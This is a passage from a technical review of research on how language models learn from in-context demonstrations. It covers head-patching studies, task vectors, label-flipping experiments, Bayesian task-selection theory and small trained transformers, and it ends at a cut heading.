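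There is also evidence that demonstrations change how the model encodes a text. Cho and colleagues found that the model's encoding came closer to that of a separate sentence encoder as the number of demonstrations rose. Without demonstrations, the model encoded texts worse when their wording was hard for it to predict, and with eight demonstrations this relationship disappeared. Kirsanov and colleagues similarly found that demonstrations made categories easier to separate in the representations of the query's own words. Both studies measured the quality of the encoding, and neither shows that the retrieval depends on the improvement.

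Bakalova and colleagues' parallel circuit provides a causal test of whether the query's words need information from the demonstrations, although they didn't design it for that purpose. In this circuit, the query's words can attend only to random words in place of the demonstrations. The model still reached at least 85% of its full accuracy on three tasks, so on those tasks the query's words need little or nothing from the demonstrations' content. In the capitals task, the query's words do receive useful information from the earlier countries, and the model uses the resulting shift in their states to produce part of that information's effect on the answer. The shift may still not be necessary, since Hendel and colleagues' task vectors worked almost as well as demonstrations on the same task, in another model, without changing those words' states.

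The demonstrations change the representation much more at the arrow, where the model answers, than at the query. They supply the repeat signal and the label that the readers copy. The evidence therefore suggests that, in two-class labelling, the model can largely compute the query's class without demonstrations and uses that class to retrieve a label from them, after which the representation at the arrow changes greatly.

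The main open question is whether demonstrations determine which class the query code carries. "The soup was cold" describes something unpleasant and is about food, so it could be grouped with complaints in one prompt and with recipes in another. If the two query heads produced a different code for it after each set of demonstrations, the context would be shaping the query before the lookup begins. If they produced the same code, containing both classes, the choice would have to come from the labels' keys or from the readers.

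## Whether context selects existing computations: tests in pretrained models

The claim that demonstrations *select* computations already in the weights is worth testing only if it rules something out. Three more specific accounts predict different things as the number of demonstrations grows:

| Account | Prediction as demonstrations are added | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Amplification: the same components act more strongly | The same heads lead throughout, and their effects grow | Heads with no effect after one demonstration matter greatly after ten |
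| Recruitment: different components take over | New heads become important, and early ones may stop mattering | The same few heads lead throughout |
| Recombination: known components work together in a new way | A familiar computation continues, and a further step changes its result | Blocking the further step also destroys the familiar computation |

Suppose after one demonstration, head P raises the right answer's margin by 1 nat and head Q raises it by 0.1. If the effects after ten demonstrations are 8 and 0.8 nats, the model has amplified both heads' effects, whereas if they are 1 and 7, it has recruited Q. These effect sizes can't show recombination, which depends on what the heads pass to one another. A model could also amplify, recruit and recombine at once.

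### One rule over arbitrary words

Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, compared amplification with recruitment by following one circuit in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B, with 0 to 10 demonstrations. A two-shot prompt might run:

```
lamp^river^lamp
stone^glove^stone
tiger^cloud^
```

The rule here is ABA, so the answer is "tiger". Under the other rule, ABB, the demonstrations would end in "river" and "glove", and the answer would be "cloud". The words are random, so their meanings don't help.

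Yang, Campbell and others had already described a circuit for this task in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), mainly in a large model that was already accurate. It has three stages:

1. At the last word of each demonstration, *symbolic abstraction heads* turn the words into variables, such as "same as the first word".
2. At the end of the query, *symbolic induction heads* continue the pattern of variables.
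3. *Retrieval heads*, also at the end of the query, find the word that the predicted variable stands for.

Wessel looked for heads that carry the rule by patching activations between prompts with different rules but the same answer. For example, the answer is "tiger" both for "tiger^cloud^" after ABA demonstrations and for "cloud^tiger^" after ABB demonstrations. If patching a head's output from the ABA run into the ABB run shifts the prediction towards "cloud", the head must carry the rule, because a head that carried only the word "tiger" would not change the answer. The score is the change in the log ratio of the two words' probabilities, in nats. To find retrieval heads, Wessel kept the rule fixed and varied the words.

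These are the scores of some leading heads, averaged over both rules:

| Model and head | 1 demonstration | 2 | 4 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, induction (layer 14) | 1.40 | 2.73 | 5.78 | 9.02 |
| Gemma, retrieval (layer 18) | 0.82 | 2.48 | 3.94 | 6.73 |
| Llama, induction (layer 13) | 1.47 | 2.55 | 4.60 | 6.39 |
| Llama, retrieval (layer 16) | 2.58 | 3.75 | 5.42 | 7.47 |
| Qwen, induction (layer 20) | 2.20 | 3.51 | 2.59 | 1.67 |
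| Qwen, retrieval (layer 24) | 1.19 | 2.18 | 3.26 | 3.69 |

Gemma is the clearest case of amplification. On the ABB rule alone, its leading induction head went from 0.9 to 7.4, the roughly eightfold growth that Wessel emphasises. In Gemma and Llama, three or four of the top five heads at each stage stayed in the top five at all four prompt lengths. Unrelated rankings would share almost none.

Qwen fits less well. Its leading induction head was most important with two demonstrations and less important with ten than with one. Only one induction head stayed in its top five throughout. Wessel attributes this to reranking among the leading heads rather than new heads entering. But even in Qwen's top ten, only four induction heads and five abstraction heads remained at every number of demonstrations. That is far more than chance would produce, but some new heads may still have been recruited.

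There are signs of recruitment in Gemma too. Two abstraction heads scored at most 0.14 after one demonstration, which put them outside the top five, but scored 1.72 and 1.30 after ten. In Wessel's tests of Gemma on letter puzzles such as "a b c" becoming "a b d", a head in layer 8 went from 0.05 to 2.39 and became the leading abstraction head. Whether to call this recruitment or very steep amplification depends partly on how the terms are defined. A sharper criterion would be whether removing the head does more harm than removing a random head when the model is given a one-shot prompt.

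The method may also overstate how stable the circuit is. Wessel scored heads only on pairs of prompts that the model answered correctly, and with one demonstration Gemma got only 17% of ABA prompts right. The one-shot scores therefore come from the minority of cases in which the circuit, or something like it, already worked. The method also detects only differences between the two rules, so heads that help equally with both could appear or disappear as demonstrations are added without being detected.

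The abstraction scores are also hard to compare between prompts with different numbers of demonstrations, because Wessel patched those heads at the last word of every demonstration. That means one position in a one-shot prompt and ten in a ten-shot prompt. The score for Gemma's leading abstraction head rose from 0.50 to 2.07, but that could happen without the head acting more strongly at any single position.

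### Ten-shot activations in shorter prompts

Wessel then copied the outputs of the circuit's heads from ten-shot runs into shorter prompts. If the longer prompt had built something quite different, its activations would probably be of little use there. These are the accuracies on the ABA rule, in per cent:

| Model and prompt | Before patching | Induction heads | Induction heads, from a prompt with other words | Retrieval heads | All stages |
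|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 0-shot | 1.0 | 31.0 | 23.0 | 17.5 | 56.0 |
| Gemma, 1-shot | 16.5 | 70.5 | 54.0 | 67.0 | 87.5 |
| Llama, 0-shot | 2.5 | 35.5 | 38.5 | 48.0 | 72.0 |
| Llama, 1-shot | 59.5 | 83.0 | 83.0 | 84.5 | 94.5 |
| Qwen, 0-shot | 0.0 | 6.5 | 1.0 | 15.5 | 44.0 |
| Qwen, 1-shot | 27.0 | 82.5 | 56.0 | 86.0 | 95.5 |

The low zero-shot accuracy is expected, since "tiger^cloud^" on its own gives no hint of the rule. The model tended to answer "tiger" with ABA activations and "cloud" with ABB activations. Patching random heads outside the circuit had little effect. As with task vectors, the zero-shot patches left the hidden states of the query's words unchanged.

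Part of the improvement may come from copying the answer. The patched activations came from a ten-shot prompt with the same query, so the retrieval heads' activations could already contain "tiger". Wessel argues that if so, patching the retrieval heads alone would restore full accuracy, but in Gemma it gave only 67%. Copying therefore can't be the whole explanation, though it could still be a large part of it.

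Induction heads from prompts with entirely different words are a better test, because the answer isn't in those prompts. In one-shot Gemma they raised accuracy from 17% to 54%, and in Llama they worked as well as heads from matching prompts. In zero-shot Qwen they raised accuracy on the ABB rule from 2.5% to 26.5% but had almost no effect on the ABA rule.

Wessel also built function vectors from the ten-shot outputs of 29 Gemma heads. Adding one to zero-shot prompts raised ABA accuracy from 1% to 86%. Removing the nine retrieval heads cut this to 13%, while removing the seven induction heads cut it only to 65%, and on ABB removing them made no difference. The vector seems to do much of the induction heads' work, but something still has to fetch the word. (Wessel didn't compare this with removing nine other heads.)

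Wessel had to multiply the vector by 25 to get 86%, though. At its natural size, the vector raised accuracy only to 2%. The experiment shows that the later layers can apply the rule given a strong enough signal, but it doesn't faithfully reproduce what ten demonstrations do.

Together, the patching results support Wessel's view that demonstrations are input to a latent computation. But the task favours that view, because the rule only determines which of two words to copy. On the letter puzzles, where the model has to produce a letter that may not be in the query, Gemma's leading induction and retrieval heads were the same as before, but its abstraction heads were mostly different. Wessel didn't repeat the patching on those puzzles.

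### Heads that matter for some labels and not others

A change in which heads matter doesn't necessarily mean that new heads have become active. Gao and Gao found that many more reader heads contribute when the labels are meaningful words, such as "animal" and "food", than when they are symbols, such as "foo" and "bar". In Qwen3-4B, a search on prompts with word labels found 73 additional heads in layers 16–27.

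The additional heads attend in the same way when the labels are symbols, but their output then has little effect on the answer. Gao and Gao suggest that more heads can turn the representation of a word like "animal" into a prediction. The heads behave in much the same way but read different representations. This looks like recruitment when heads are ranked by their effect on the answer, because the ranking can't distinguish it from a head that starts attending to something new. Tests of recruitment therefore need to look at attention as well.

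### Adding one to an ordinary sum

The tasks so far involve copying a word or a label. Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, studied one in which the model has to modify a result of its own:

```
1+1=3
2+2=5
3+3=
```

The expected answer is 7, the ordinary sum plus one. All six models in the study learned this from examples, and Llama 3 8B and Phi-4 were nearly perfect with eight examples. In these tests, none of the examples had the same answer as the query, so copying an earlier answer wouldn't work.

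Ye and colleagues traced the computation in Gemma 2 9B by *path patching*, a form of activation patching that passes a changed activation only to chosen later components. They propose this account:

1. At the first "=", the model prepares the ordinary answer, 2.
2. The next token is 3. There, *previous-token heads* attend back to the "=" and register the discrepancy.
3. At the last "=", the model prepares 6. *Function-induction heads* attend to the earlier answers and bring over the instruction to add one.
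4. Heads in the last two layers help to turn the combined information into the answer, 7.

The heads in step 3 attend much like ordinary induction heads, but they copy a change to be made instead of a token.

With 16 examples, the model got 86% of off-by-one addition problems right. Ye and colleagues replaced the outputs of six function-induction heads with their outputs from a prompt of correct sums. Accuracy fell to 0%, and the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Replacing the outputs of six random heads changed little. The model could still do ordinary addition and had lost only the off-by-one adjustment, as recombination predicts.

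The replacement outputs came from prompts in which every sum was correct, so they may themselves have caused the model to leave its answer unchanged. The experiment therefore shows that the difference between the two tasks passes through these heads, but not what the model would do without them.

Different heads contribute different parts of the computation. Ye and colleagues added each head's output to simple prompts such as "2=2" followed by "3=", where the model would normally answer 3. One head promoted the next number, another promoted all larger digits, and others suppressed the original number or the one below it. Together, the outputs of nine heads amounted to "add one". When the examples used an offset of two, or a negative offset, the same heads produced different outputs. So the demonstrations here determine what the heads write, not just how strongly a fixed "add one" mechanism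 acts.

Replacing the outputs of the same six heads also impaired performance on off-by-two addition, multiple-choice questions with every answer shifted by one letter, and a cipher that shifts letters by two places. Some ability remained on the last two tasks, so other components must contribute to them.

Base-8 addition shows where the mechanism runs out. Base 8 has no digits 8 or 9, so the model can sometimes turn an ordinary sum into the right answer by adjusting one or both digits. With 32 examples in each prompt, Ye and colleagues counted how often it adjusted the right digits:

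| Example | Base-10 answer | Base-8 answer | Digits to adjust | Right digits adjusted, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 + 16 | 76 | 76 | None | 93 |
| 25 + 16 | 41 | 43 | Last | 14 |
| 13 + 35 | 48 | 50 | Both | 16 |

The model usually left the ordinary sum unchanged. It could learn to shift every answer, but not to shift answers only under certain conditions.

Whether off-by-one addition counts as selection depends on what is being selected. Ye and colleagues consider the task unlikely to have been common in training, so the model probably isn't recognising a complete task it has met before. Instead, it newly combines ordinary addition with what appears to be an existing, general way of carrying a shift from examples to a new case. These heads also had no overlap with the function-vector heads identified in earlier work on Llama 2 7B, which lie in earlier layers. Demonstrations therefore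 seem able to specify a task in more than one way.

### A subspace shared between sets of examples

In *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for continuity in hidden states rather than heads. In their main task, a reverse dictionary, a model reads "Earth's natural satellite" and has to answer "moon". Llama 3.1 70B got 75% right with one demonstration and 88% with 24.

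They collected hidden states at the last token for many descriptions, found the directions in which the states varied most, and kept the ones shared by the middle and late layers. Within this *conceptual subspace*, the arrangement of concepts became more similar across different sets of demonstrations as the number of examples in each set grew from 1 to 24.

To test whether the model uses the subspace, Xu and colleagues corrupted a prompt and then restored only the part of the hidden state inside the subspace. With 24 demonstrations, this recovered up to 91% of the lost log probability after they corrupted the example descriptions, 88% after the example words, and 98% after the query. Restoring a random subspace of the same size recovered far less.

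In another test, they took the difference between two concepts under one set of demonstrations, rotated it to fit the subspace from a second set, and added it to a hidden state from the second set. A difference that leads from "sun" to "moon" in the first context should do the same in the second. The predictions changed as expected, almost as much as when the difference came from the same context.

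Xu and colleagues chose the directions that best distinguish one query from another, so the random subspace is an easy control to beat, as in Ransome's experiment on word grids. A fairer control would use directions that have equally large variation but that the layers don't share.

Removing the subspace lowered the log probability of the right word by more than 1 at the most sensitive layers, which cut its probability to less than 37% of the original. The damage was serious but not total, so other directions must carry some of the information. The damage also shrank as demonstrations were added, which is hard to reconcile with a simple account in which the model relies increasingly on the subspace. Keeping *only* the subspace, however, preserved performance through most layers.

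Xu and colleagues describe the model as constructing the subspace from context, but their results fit equally well if the model learned the arrangement of concepts in training and demonstrations make it easier to access. The model certainly didn't learn from the demonstrations that the moon orbits the Earth. One could distinguish these explanations by giving the same descriptions after demonstrations that call for a different relation, such as the opposite of the described thing, and checking whether the arrangement stays the same.

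### What random labels leave intact

The behavioural case for selection began with *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and others, 2022), which reported that giving the examples random labels barely reduced accuracy. If the labels can be wrong, the model can't be learning the task from them. It must already be able to classify the texts, and the demonstrations only show it what kind of answer to give.

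The result is weaker in some more recent models. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, asked models to label short descriptions as "dog", "cat", "bird" or "fish". In three models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, accuracy was 78–92% with eight correctly labelled, balanced examples and 45–73% with random labels. Random labels therefore lowered accuracy substantially, but it stayed above the 25% expected from guessing.

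On this task, demonstrations mostly indicated which words count as answers. Without them, the models in Liu's tests ranked the correct label first among the four labels about 80–95% of the time, but gave it a probability of at most 0.2% because they put most of the probability on other kinds of continuation. Correct demonstrations raised the correct label's probability to between 33% and 82% but did not improve the ranking.

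Few-shot examples can also override what the model learned in pretraining. When all eight examples had the same wrong label, accuracy fell to zero. When the labels were a mixture of five nonsense words, a correct answer such as "dog" got less than 0.2%, while the five words together got 42–67%.

When "dog" was missing from the labels but "cat", "bird" and "fish" were present, two of the three models still chose "dog" for about 45% of the dog descriptions. Liu's conclusion that models treat the labels they have seen as a complete list of possible answers is therefore too strong.

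Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, found that partly different attention heads handle task recognition and task learning. Task-recognition heads move the hidden state at the last token towards the directions for the possible labels, regardless of which label is correct. Task-learning heads turn it towards the correct label. Induction heads overlap mainly with the task-recognition heads. Random labels would still provide much of the information that task-recognition heads use, but would give task-learning heads poor information, which may be why accuracy falls without collapsing.

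### Flipped labels and secret substitutions

Unlike random labels, flipped labels contain a rule to learn, because every pleasant sentence is labeled "negative" and every unpleasant one "positive". A model that follows them has adopted a mapping that contradicts its training. In 2023, Wei and others found that only large models did so. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that the effect of flipped examples can be partial, and that it appears in smaller models too.

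Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, argues that models with 1 to 12 billion parameters can't learn flipped labels. The main evidence is a "semantic override rate" of zero, but this measure counts an answer only if it matches both the true label and the flipped one. Those two labels always differ, so the rate would be zero for any model.

On two sets of film reviews, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct was right 92–94% of the time when given eight correctly labeled examples. When the eight examples had flipped labels, it followed the flipped labels 52–53% of the time, which is about chance. So the model hadn't adopted the reversed rule, but it had largely stopped following the original one. The prompt also told the model to classify the sentiment as usual, which conflicted with the flipped examples.

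Gao and Gao, who used base models, no instruction and 12 demonstrations, measured the effects of the demonstrations and of the label words' meanings at four model sizes. With swapped names, the two work against each other:

| Qwen3 base model | Part that follows the demonstrations (nats) | Part that follows word meanings (nats) | Margin with swapped names (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 1.07 | 1.10 | −0.03 |
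| 1.7B | 1.72 | 1.58 | 0.14 |
| 4B | 2.87 | 2.52 | 0.35 |
| 8B | 3.90 | 2.85 | 1.05 |

Even the smallest model responded to the demonstrations, but the two influences on its answer cancelled out. Both influences were stronger in larger models, but the one that follows the demonstrations grew faster. At 8B, the answer that fitted the flipped examples was on average nearly three times as likely as the other. In this model family, the balance between the two influences changes gradually with size, even though the result looks like an ability that appears at a certain size.

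Other results are consistent with this. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that all the models it tested could learn flipped labels, with the largest gains in models that use self-attention. In one setting of *Seeing the Unseen* (2026), a paper on detecting illicit promotion, inverted labels worked badly at first but eventually did about as well as the original ones.

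Examples can also change a mapping when a written rule does not. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave Mistral 7B political texts and a codebook with the definitions reassigned to different labels. On news reports of protests, the model followed the new definitions 11% of the time and the labels' original meanings 56% of the time. Changing the labels on demonstrations did redirect its answers.

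This influence may not require much understanding of the new rule. On the two tasks where similar examples helped most, Mishra and colleagues got 74–93% of the improvement without the language model, by predicting the most common label among those examples. A model that looks up the labels of similar texts would follow a flipped mapping the same way it follows a correct one.

Fang, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *ICL CIPHERS*, changed the texts instead of the labels. They replaced many of the words with unrelated ones, either consistently, so that "love" always became "today", or with a new random word each time. Only the consistent substitutions have a pattern to learn. With 20 demonstrations, accuracy was higher with consistent substitutions in 13 of 16 combinations of model and dataset. On Amazon reviews, Llama 3.1 8B scored 72.3% with consistent substitutions and 64.7% with random ones.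 With 50 demonstrations, the gap was 10 points.

The model could have benefited without decoding the cipher, by learning that reviews containing "today" tend to be positive without learning that "today" stands for "love". Either way, the association came from the prompt, because ordinary text would not have supplied it.

### The sense of selection that survives

The strongest selection claim is that demonstrations identify a complete task learned in training, which the model then carries out. This may be nearly right for naming capitals or for Liu's animals, where models can already rank the answers correctly. It doesn't fit off-by-one addition, consistent substitutions or the 8B model's response to flipped labels, because part of the rule in those cases has to come from the prompt.

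A more modest version holds up better, in which training gives the model general procedures, such as continuing a pattern of variables, looking up the labels of similar sentences or applying a shift to a result. Demonstrations activate some of these procedures and supply the content they work on. Similarly, a pocket calculator's circuits don't change when someone enters a sum, but it doesn't store the answer to every sum.

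This version allows large changes in the internal representations, since applying a familiar procedure to new content produces new hidden states. It also allows recombination, and some recruitment, as long as the recruited heads perform a function they learned in training. The problem is that it allows almost anything, because one can always describe a new ability as an old procedure with new input.

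The hypothesis that context selects existing computations can be tested where it predicts failure. If demonstrations can only provide input to procedures the model already has, adding more of them shouldn't help when a necessary step is missing. Two results fit that prediction. In Gao and Gao's experiments, information about whether a count was odd or even never reached the label tokens, however many examples were given. After 32 examples of base-8 addition, Gemma still mostly failed to learn when to adjust a digit. A better prompt might still have produced the missing step in either case, but a model that could build any computation it needed from examples should have had less trouble with both tasks.

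## Small trained models and mathematical accounts

Nobody can list every task in a large language model's training data, so when Gemma learns off-by-one addition from examples, it may be inferring a new rule or recalling something similar. Training a small transformer from scratch removes this doubt, because the experimenter chooses every training task and can test the model on one that was left out. However, the tasks are artificial, so these experiments can show that transformers are able to learn a mechanism, but language models may not use it.

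### Recognising a process or counting what followed

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained two-layer transformers to predict the next state in sequences of states generated by Markov chains. In a Markov chain, the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. Each training sequence came from one of a fixed set of chains.

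Suppose the sequence so far is A B A C A B A. A model could count what followed each earlier A. B followed it twice and C once, so B gets a probability of 2/3 and C gets 1/3. This works for any chain, including one that wasn't in training. Alternatively, the model could identify which training chain produced the sequence and use the probabilities it has stored for that chain. This takes fewer observations, but it requires storing every chain, and it fails on new ones.

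Gibson and colleagues found a separate circuit for each method. The counting circuit is an induction circuit that averages over all the states that followed earlier occurrences of the current state.

The recognition circuit has three steps:

1. The first layer encodes each pair of neighbouring states.
2. Attention in the second layer averages these encodings over the whole sequence, without looking for matches. The average is a task vector.
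3. The last multilayer perceptron combines the task vector with the current state to predict the next one.

To test the recognition circuit, Gibson and colleagues took the task vector from a sequence generated by one chain and patched it into a sequence generated by another. The model then made predictions that followed the first chain. Patching task vectors in language models has a similar effect, but here the researchers also know how the model builds the vector.

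Which circuit a model ended up with depended mostly on how many chains were in its training data:

| Chains in training | Circuit |
|---|---|
| Fewer than about 94 | Recognition |
| About 94 to 7,000 | Counting at first, then recognition after enough training |
| More than about 7,000 | Counting |

The lower boundary depends on how quickly the model learns each of the two circuits during training. Slowing the counting circuit's learning roughly doubled the threshold, and making memorising easier by telling the model which chain it was seeing raised it about tenfold. The upper boundary seems to be a limit on what the model can store and retrieve. The figure of 7,000 is an extrapolation, and a second method gave about 5,000.

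A model can have a task vector without recalling a known task. A simplified network with no induction head predicted new chains well when its task vector was large enough and its training data varied enough. The vector then contained the transition statistics themselves. In the two-layer transformers that memorised, the task vector mainly indicated which training chain was likely.

### Selection as a weighted average

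The theory that context selects a known task has an exact form, which Xie and others proposed in 2022. The model's prediction is an average over the tasks in its training data, weighted by how probable each task is given the prompt:

P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(answer | task, query) × P(task | prompt)

By Bayes' rule, each task's weight is proportional to how common the task was in training multiplied by how probable the demonstrations are under that task.

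In a hypothetical example, two tasks were equally common in training. Task A labels an unpleasant sentence "bar" 90% of the time, and task B does so 20% of the time. The prompt contains two unpleasant sentences, both labelled "bar". Under task A the probability of those labels is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and under task B it is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Task A therefore gets a weight of 0.81/0.85, or about 0.95. For another unpleasant sentence, the probability of "bar" is 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.2, or about 0.87.

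| Demonstrations | Weight of task A | Predicted probability of "bar" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.87 |

The prediction improves without the model learning anything new about either task. It always stays between 0.2 and 0.9, no matter how many demonstrations follow.

This limit makes the theory testable. Suppose the prompt comes from a new task in which half of all unpleasant sentences are labelled "bar". The probability of one "bar" and one "foo" is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 under task A and 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 under task B. With enough demonstrations, the average puts nearly all its weight on task B and predicts "bar" 20% of the time, whereas a model that counts the labels in the prompt would predict it 50% of the time.

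### Known tasks and new tasks inside one model

Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, looked for these weights in the hidden states. They trained small transformers on rolls of biased dice, on linear regression and on Markov chains. For each training task, they defined the task vector as the average hidden state late in sequences from that task, minus the average over all tasks. With three training tasks, hidden states in the middle layers came close to this sum:

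hidden state ≈ overall average + Σ P(task | prompt) × task vector + a vector for the current token

In the two-task example, suppose the task vectors for A and B are at 1 and −1 on a line. The state starts at 0 with no demonstrations, moves to 0.64 after one and reaches 0.91 after two. If the formula holds, the representation shift measures how far the evidence has moved the model towards one task.

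Yan and colleagues also moved hidden states to random mixtures of the task vectors, and the model's output moved towards the predictions for those mixtures. On Markov chains, the divergence between the output and these predictions fell from 0.23 to 0.06. So the mixture weights can be read from the hidden state and also affect the answer.

One experiment tested how models handle unfamiliar tasks. The models were trained on three common tasks, which made up 90% of the data, and a varying number of rare ones. Models trained on few rare tasks treated an unfamiliar task as a mixture of known ones, while those trained on many relied on statistics of the prompt itself, such as how often each number appeared. In the models trained on many rare tasks, the hidden states for unfamiliar tasks were nearly perpendicular to the task vectors.

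Two unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular anyway, so the researchers also tested whether the two kinds of task depend on different parts of the hidden state. They suppressed either the task-vector directions or a separate set of directions, and measured how much of the benefit from context was lost. A loss above 100% means the model does worse than it would with no benefit from context.

| Task type and directions suppressed | Benefit lost on common tasks | Benefit lost on unfamiliar tasks |
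|---|---|---|
| Dice, task vectors | 211% | 12% |
| Dice, other set | 4% | 96% |
| Markov chains, task vectors | 132% | 13% |
| Markov chains, other set | 2% | 100% |
| Regression, task vectors | 84% | −1% |
| Regression, other set | 3% | 85% |

This is strong evidence that one model can both recall tasks and infer new ones, using largely separate information. It is weaker evidence that the two sets of directions are naturally perpendicular, because the researchers searched for the second set only among directions perpendicular to the first. They also subtracted more than the whole component along the second set, which reverses that component instead of just removing it.

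The same geometry appears in language models, though the evidence so far is only observational. As Llama 3.1 8B Instruct read up to 128 statements by one of three personas, that persona's weight in the hidden state rose from 1/3 to 0.95. But some tasks have no task vector of this kind. When the researchers hid a long string of nested brackets among random tokens, the hidden states depended on the whole history of brackets, and no fixed vector per task could summarise them.

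### A fixed transformation and a new rule

In those experiments the model has to identify a task but needs little understanding of each input. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Transformers Learn In-Context Beyond Simple Functions?*, designed a problem that needs both. Each input x is a list of 20 numbers, and its label y is:

y = w · Φ(x) + noise

Φ is a complicated transformation that stays the same throughout training and testing, so the model can store it in its weights. The vector w is new in every prompt, so the model has to infer it from the demonstrations. The best method is to compute Φ(x) for every input and then fit a linear rule to the results. The trained 12-layer transformers were nearly as accurate as this method.

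Probes suggested that they also worked in that order. Φ(x) became easier to read from the hidden state at each input through the lower layers, then harder in the upper layers. The best possible prediction of the label became steadily easier to read with each layer. In one model, Φ(x) appeared at layer 5, the model copied it to the label's position at layer 6, and the prediction began to improve at layer 7.

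To test whether the upper layers do the learning, which probes can't show, Guo and colleagues cut a trained model after layer 4 and gave the upper part linear problems with no transformation. They had to train a small adapter to convert the problems into a form the upper layers could use. With a one-layer transformer as the adapter, the combination was nearly optimal. A one-layer transformer on its own did no better than a predictor that ignores the demonstrations, so the upper layers must have contributed most of the learning.

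Φ never changes, so the model doesn't need the demonstrations to compute Φ of the query. The lower layers can therefore represent the query fully without any shift in its hidden state. In the upper layers, the hidden state at the query has to shift because the model writes its prediction there. For the same token, the shift could be unnecessary at layer 4 and essential at layer 10.

The design guarantees that this separation is possible, so the experiment shows that transformers can learn it when a task allows it. Gao and Gao's evidence that a language model can largely classify a query without demonstrations is consistent with this. Guo and colleagues tested a case where the demonstrations determined which features of the query mattered, using several possible transformations, only one of which applied in each prompt. Probes suggested that some models learned from all the transformations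 in parallel and chose between the results afterwards. For the sentence "The soup was cold", this would mean representing both the complaint and the topic of food, then using the demonstrations to choose between them.

### Symbols with no meaning of their own

At the other extreme, Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Algebra*, gave the model nothing about the query that it could know in advance. Their four-layer transformer reads facts about *groups*, which are sets of elements with a rule for combining any two of them. One example is a clock with three hours, where one adds the hours and starts again at zero after two. If "b", "k" and "m" stand for 0, 1 and 2, the prompt might contain:

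```
kb=k, kk=m, km=
```

The answer is "b", because 1 + 2 wraps around to 0. In the next prompt, "k" might stand for 2, or for an element of another group, so the model can't store a fixed meaning for it.

The model learned several ways to find answers:

- **Copying.** If the same fact appears earlier, an attention head in the last layer copies its answer. In groups where order doesn't matter, it also copies the answer of "mk=" for "km=". The head copies wrong answers too, if someone plants them.
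- **Spotting the identity.** The fact "kb=k" shows that "b" changes nothing, so "mb=" must be "m". One head promotes both symbols in the question, and another suppresses the one that earlier facts show to be the identity.
- **Elimination.** In a group, "k" combined with different elements always gives different results. "kb=k" and "kk=m" therefore rule out "k" and "m" as answers to "km=", and only "b" is left.

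With 50 facts in the prompt, the model was 97–100% accurate on problems designed for any of these methods. It was only 60% accurate on problems that required chaining several facts together. It was nearly perfect on eight-element groups left out of training, so it can't have been recalling a known group.

Todd and colleagues found that the model uses rules for handling symbols without assigning a number to any of them, such as 1 to "k". The contextual information that mattered for these rules was mostly at the equals sign, where the model answers. Models trained on arithmetic with fixed symbols, by contrast, usually develop geometric representations of the numbers.

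These methods may explain less of the model's success than the totals suggest. Averaged over prompt lengths, the model solved 87.3% of the problems that copying can't solve, and the known methods together could solve 84.7%. But 16.9 of those 84.7 points come from chaining facts, which the model often gets wrong. If it solves about 60% of the chaining problems, the unexplained part grows from under 3 points to about 9.

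The algebra model fits the modest version of selection, in which a model learns general procedures in training and takes their content from the prompt. It can be described as averaging over known tasks only if "task" is defined broadly enough to cover groups it has never seen.

### Demonstrations as training data

Another theory treats the demonstrations as training data for a small model inside the transformer. Neural networks learn by *gradient descent*, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that reduces the error. In 2023, von Oswald and others showed that attention can produce the same result as a step of gradient descent if it has suitable weights and no softmax, the operation that makes attention weights sum to one.

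Suppose the rule is y = wx, the demonstrations are (1, 2) and (2, 4), and the query is 3. Starting from w = 0, a gradient step adds up y × x over the demonstrations and multiplies the sum by a step size, here 0.1:

w = 0.1 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 1

The prediction for the query is then 1 × 3 = 3. An attention head without softmax multiplies each value by the match between its key and the query. If the values are the labels, the keys are the inputs and the same scale applies, the head's output is:

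0.1 × [2 × (1 × 3) + 4 × (2 × 3)] = 3

Both calculations multiply the same numbers in a different order. The right answer is 6, and one step moves the prediction halfway to it. A second layer could take another step, which would bring w to 1.5 and the prediction to 4.5.

Ren and Liu (2023) point out in *Towards Understanding How Transformers Learn In-context Through a Representation Learning Lens* that this result assumes linear attention, a regression task, tokens that each contain both an input and its label, and specially constructed weights. It proves that attention can carry out gradient descent, but not that a trained language model does so. Guo and colleagues found that predictions improve steadily in the upper layers, which is consistent with gradient descent but also with any other method that works in stages.

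Ren and Liu remove most of these assumptions. They prove that the output of an ordinary softmax attention layer, whatever its weights, equals the prediction of another model after one gradient step. But the other model's training labels are the attention layer's value vectors, which needn't be related to the labels in the prompt. The loss that the step reduces is also linear in the other model's weights, so it has no minimum. The theorem holds for both random words and good demonstrations, so it can't explain why demonstrations help.

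Gradient descent may also be too simple a description of deep models. In *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?*, Raj and Reddy (2026) studied transformers that can extract only a limited amount of information from the demonstrations. A one-layer model's choice of what to extract is fixed in advance, while a deeper model can use what it extracts first to select what to extract next. Depth made no difference when the possible rules followed a Gaussian distribution, but it helped when the rules had a tree-like structure.

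To check that the deep model adapted, Raj and Reddy ran it on one rule and patched the keys from that run into a run on another rule. The error rose sharply when the two rules diverged near the root of the tree and the patch began in an early layer, but barely rose when the rules were close together or the patch began late. In this model, what the early layers have inferred about the task determines what the later layers read from the demonstrations.

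### A changed input or changed weights

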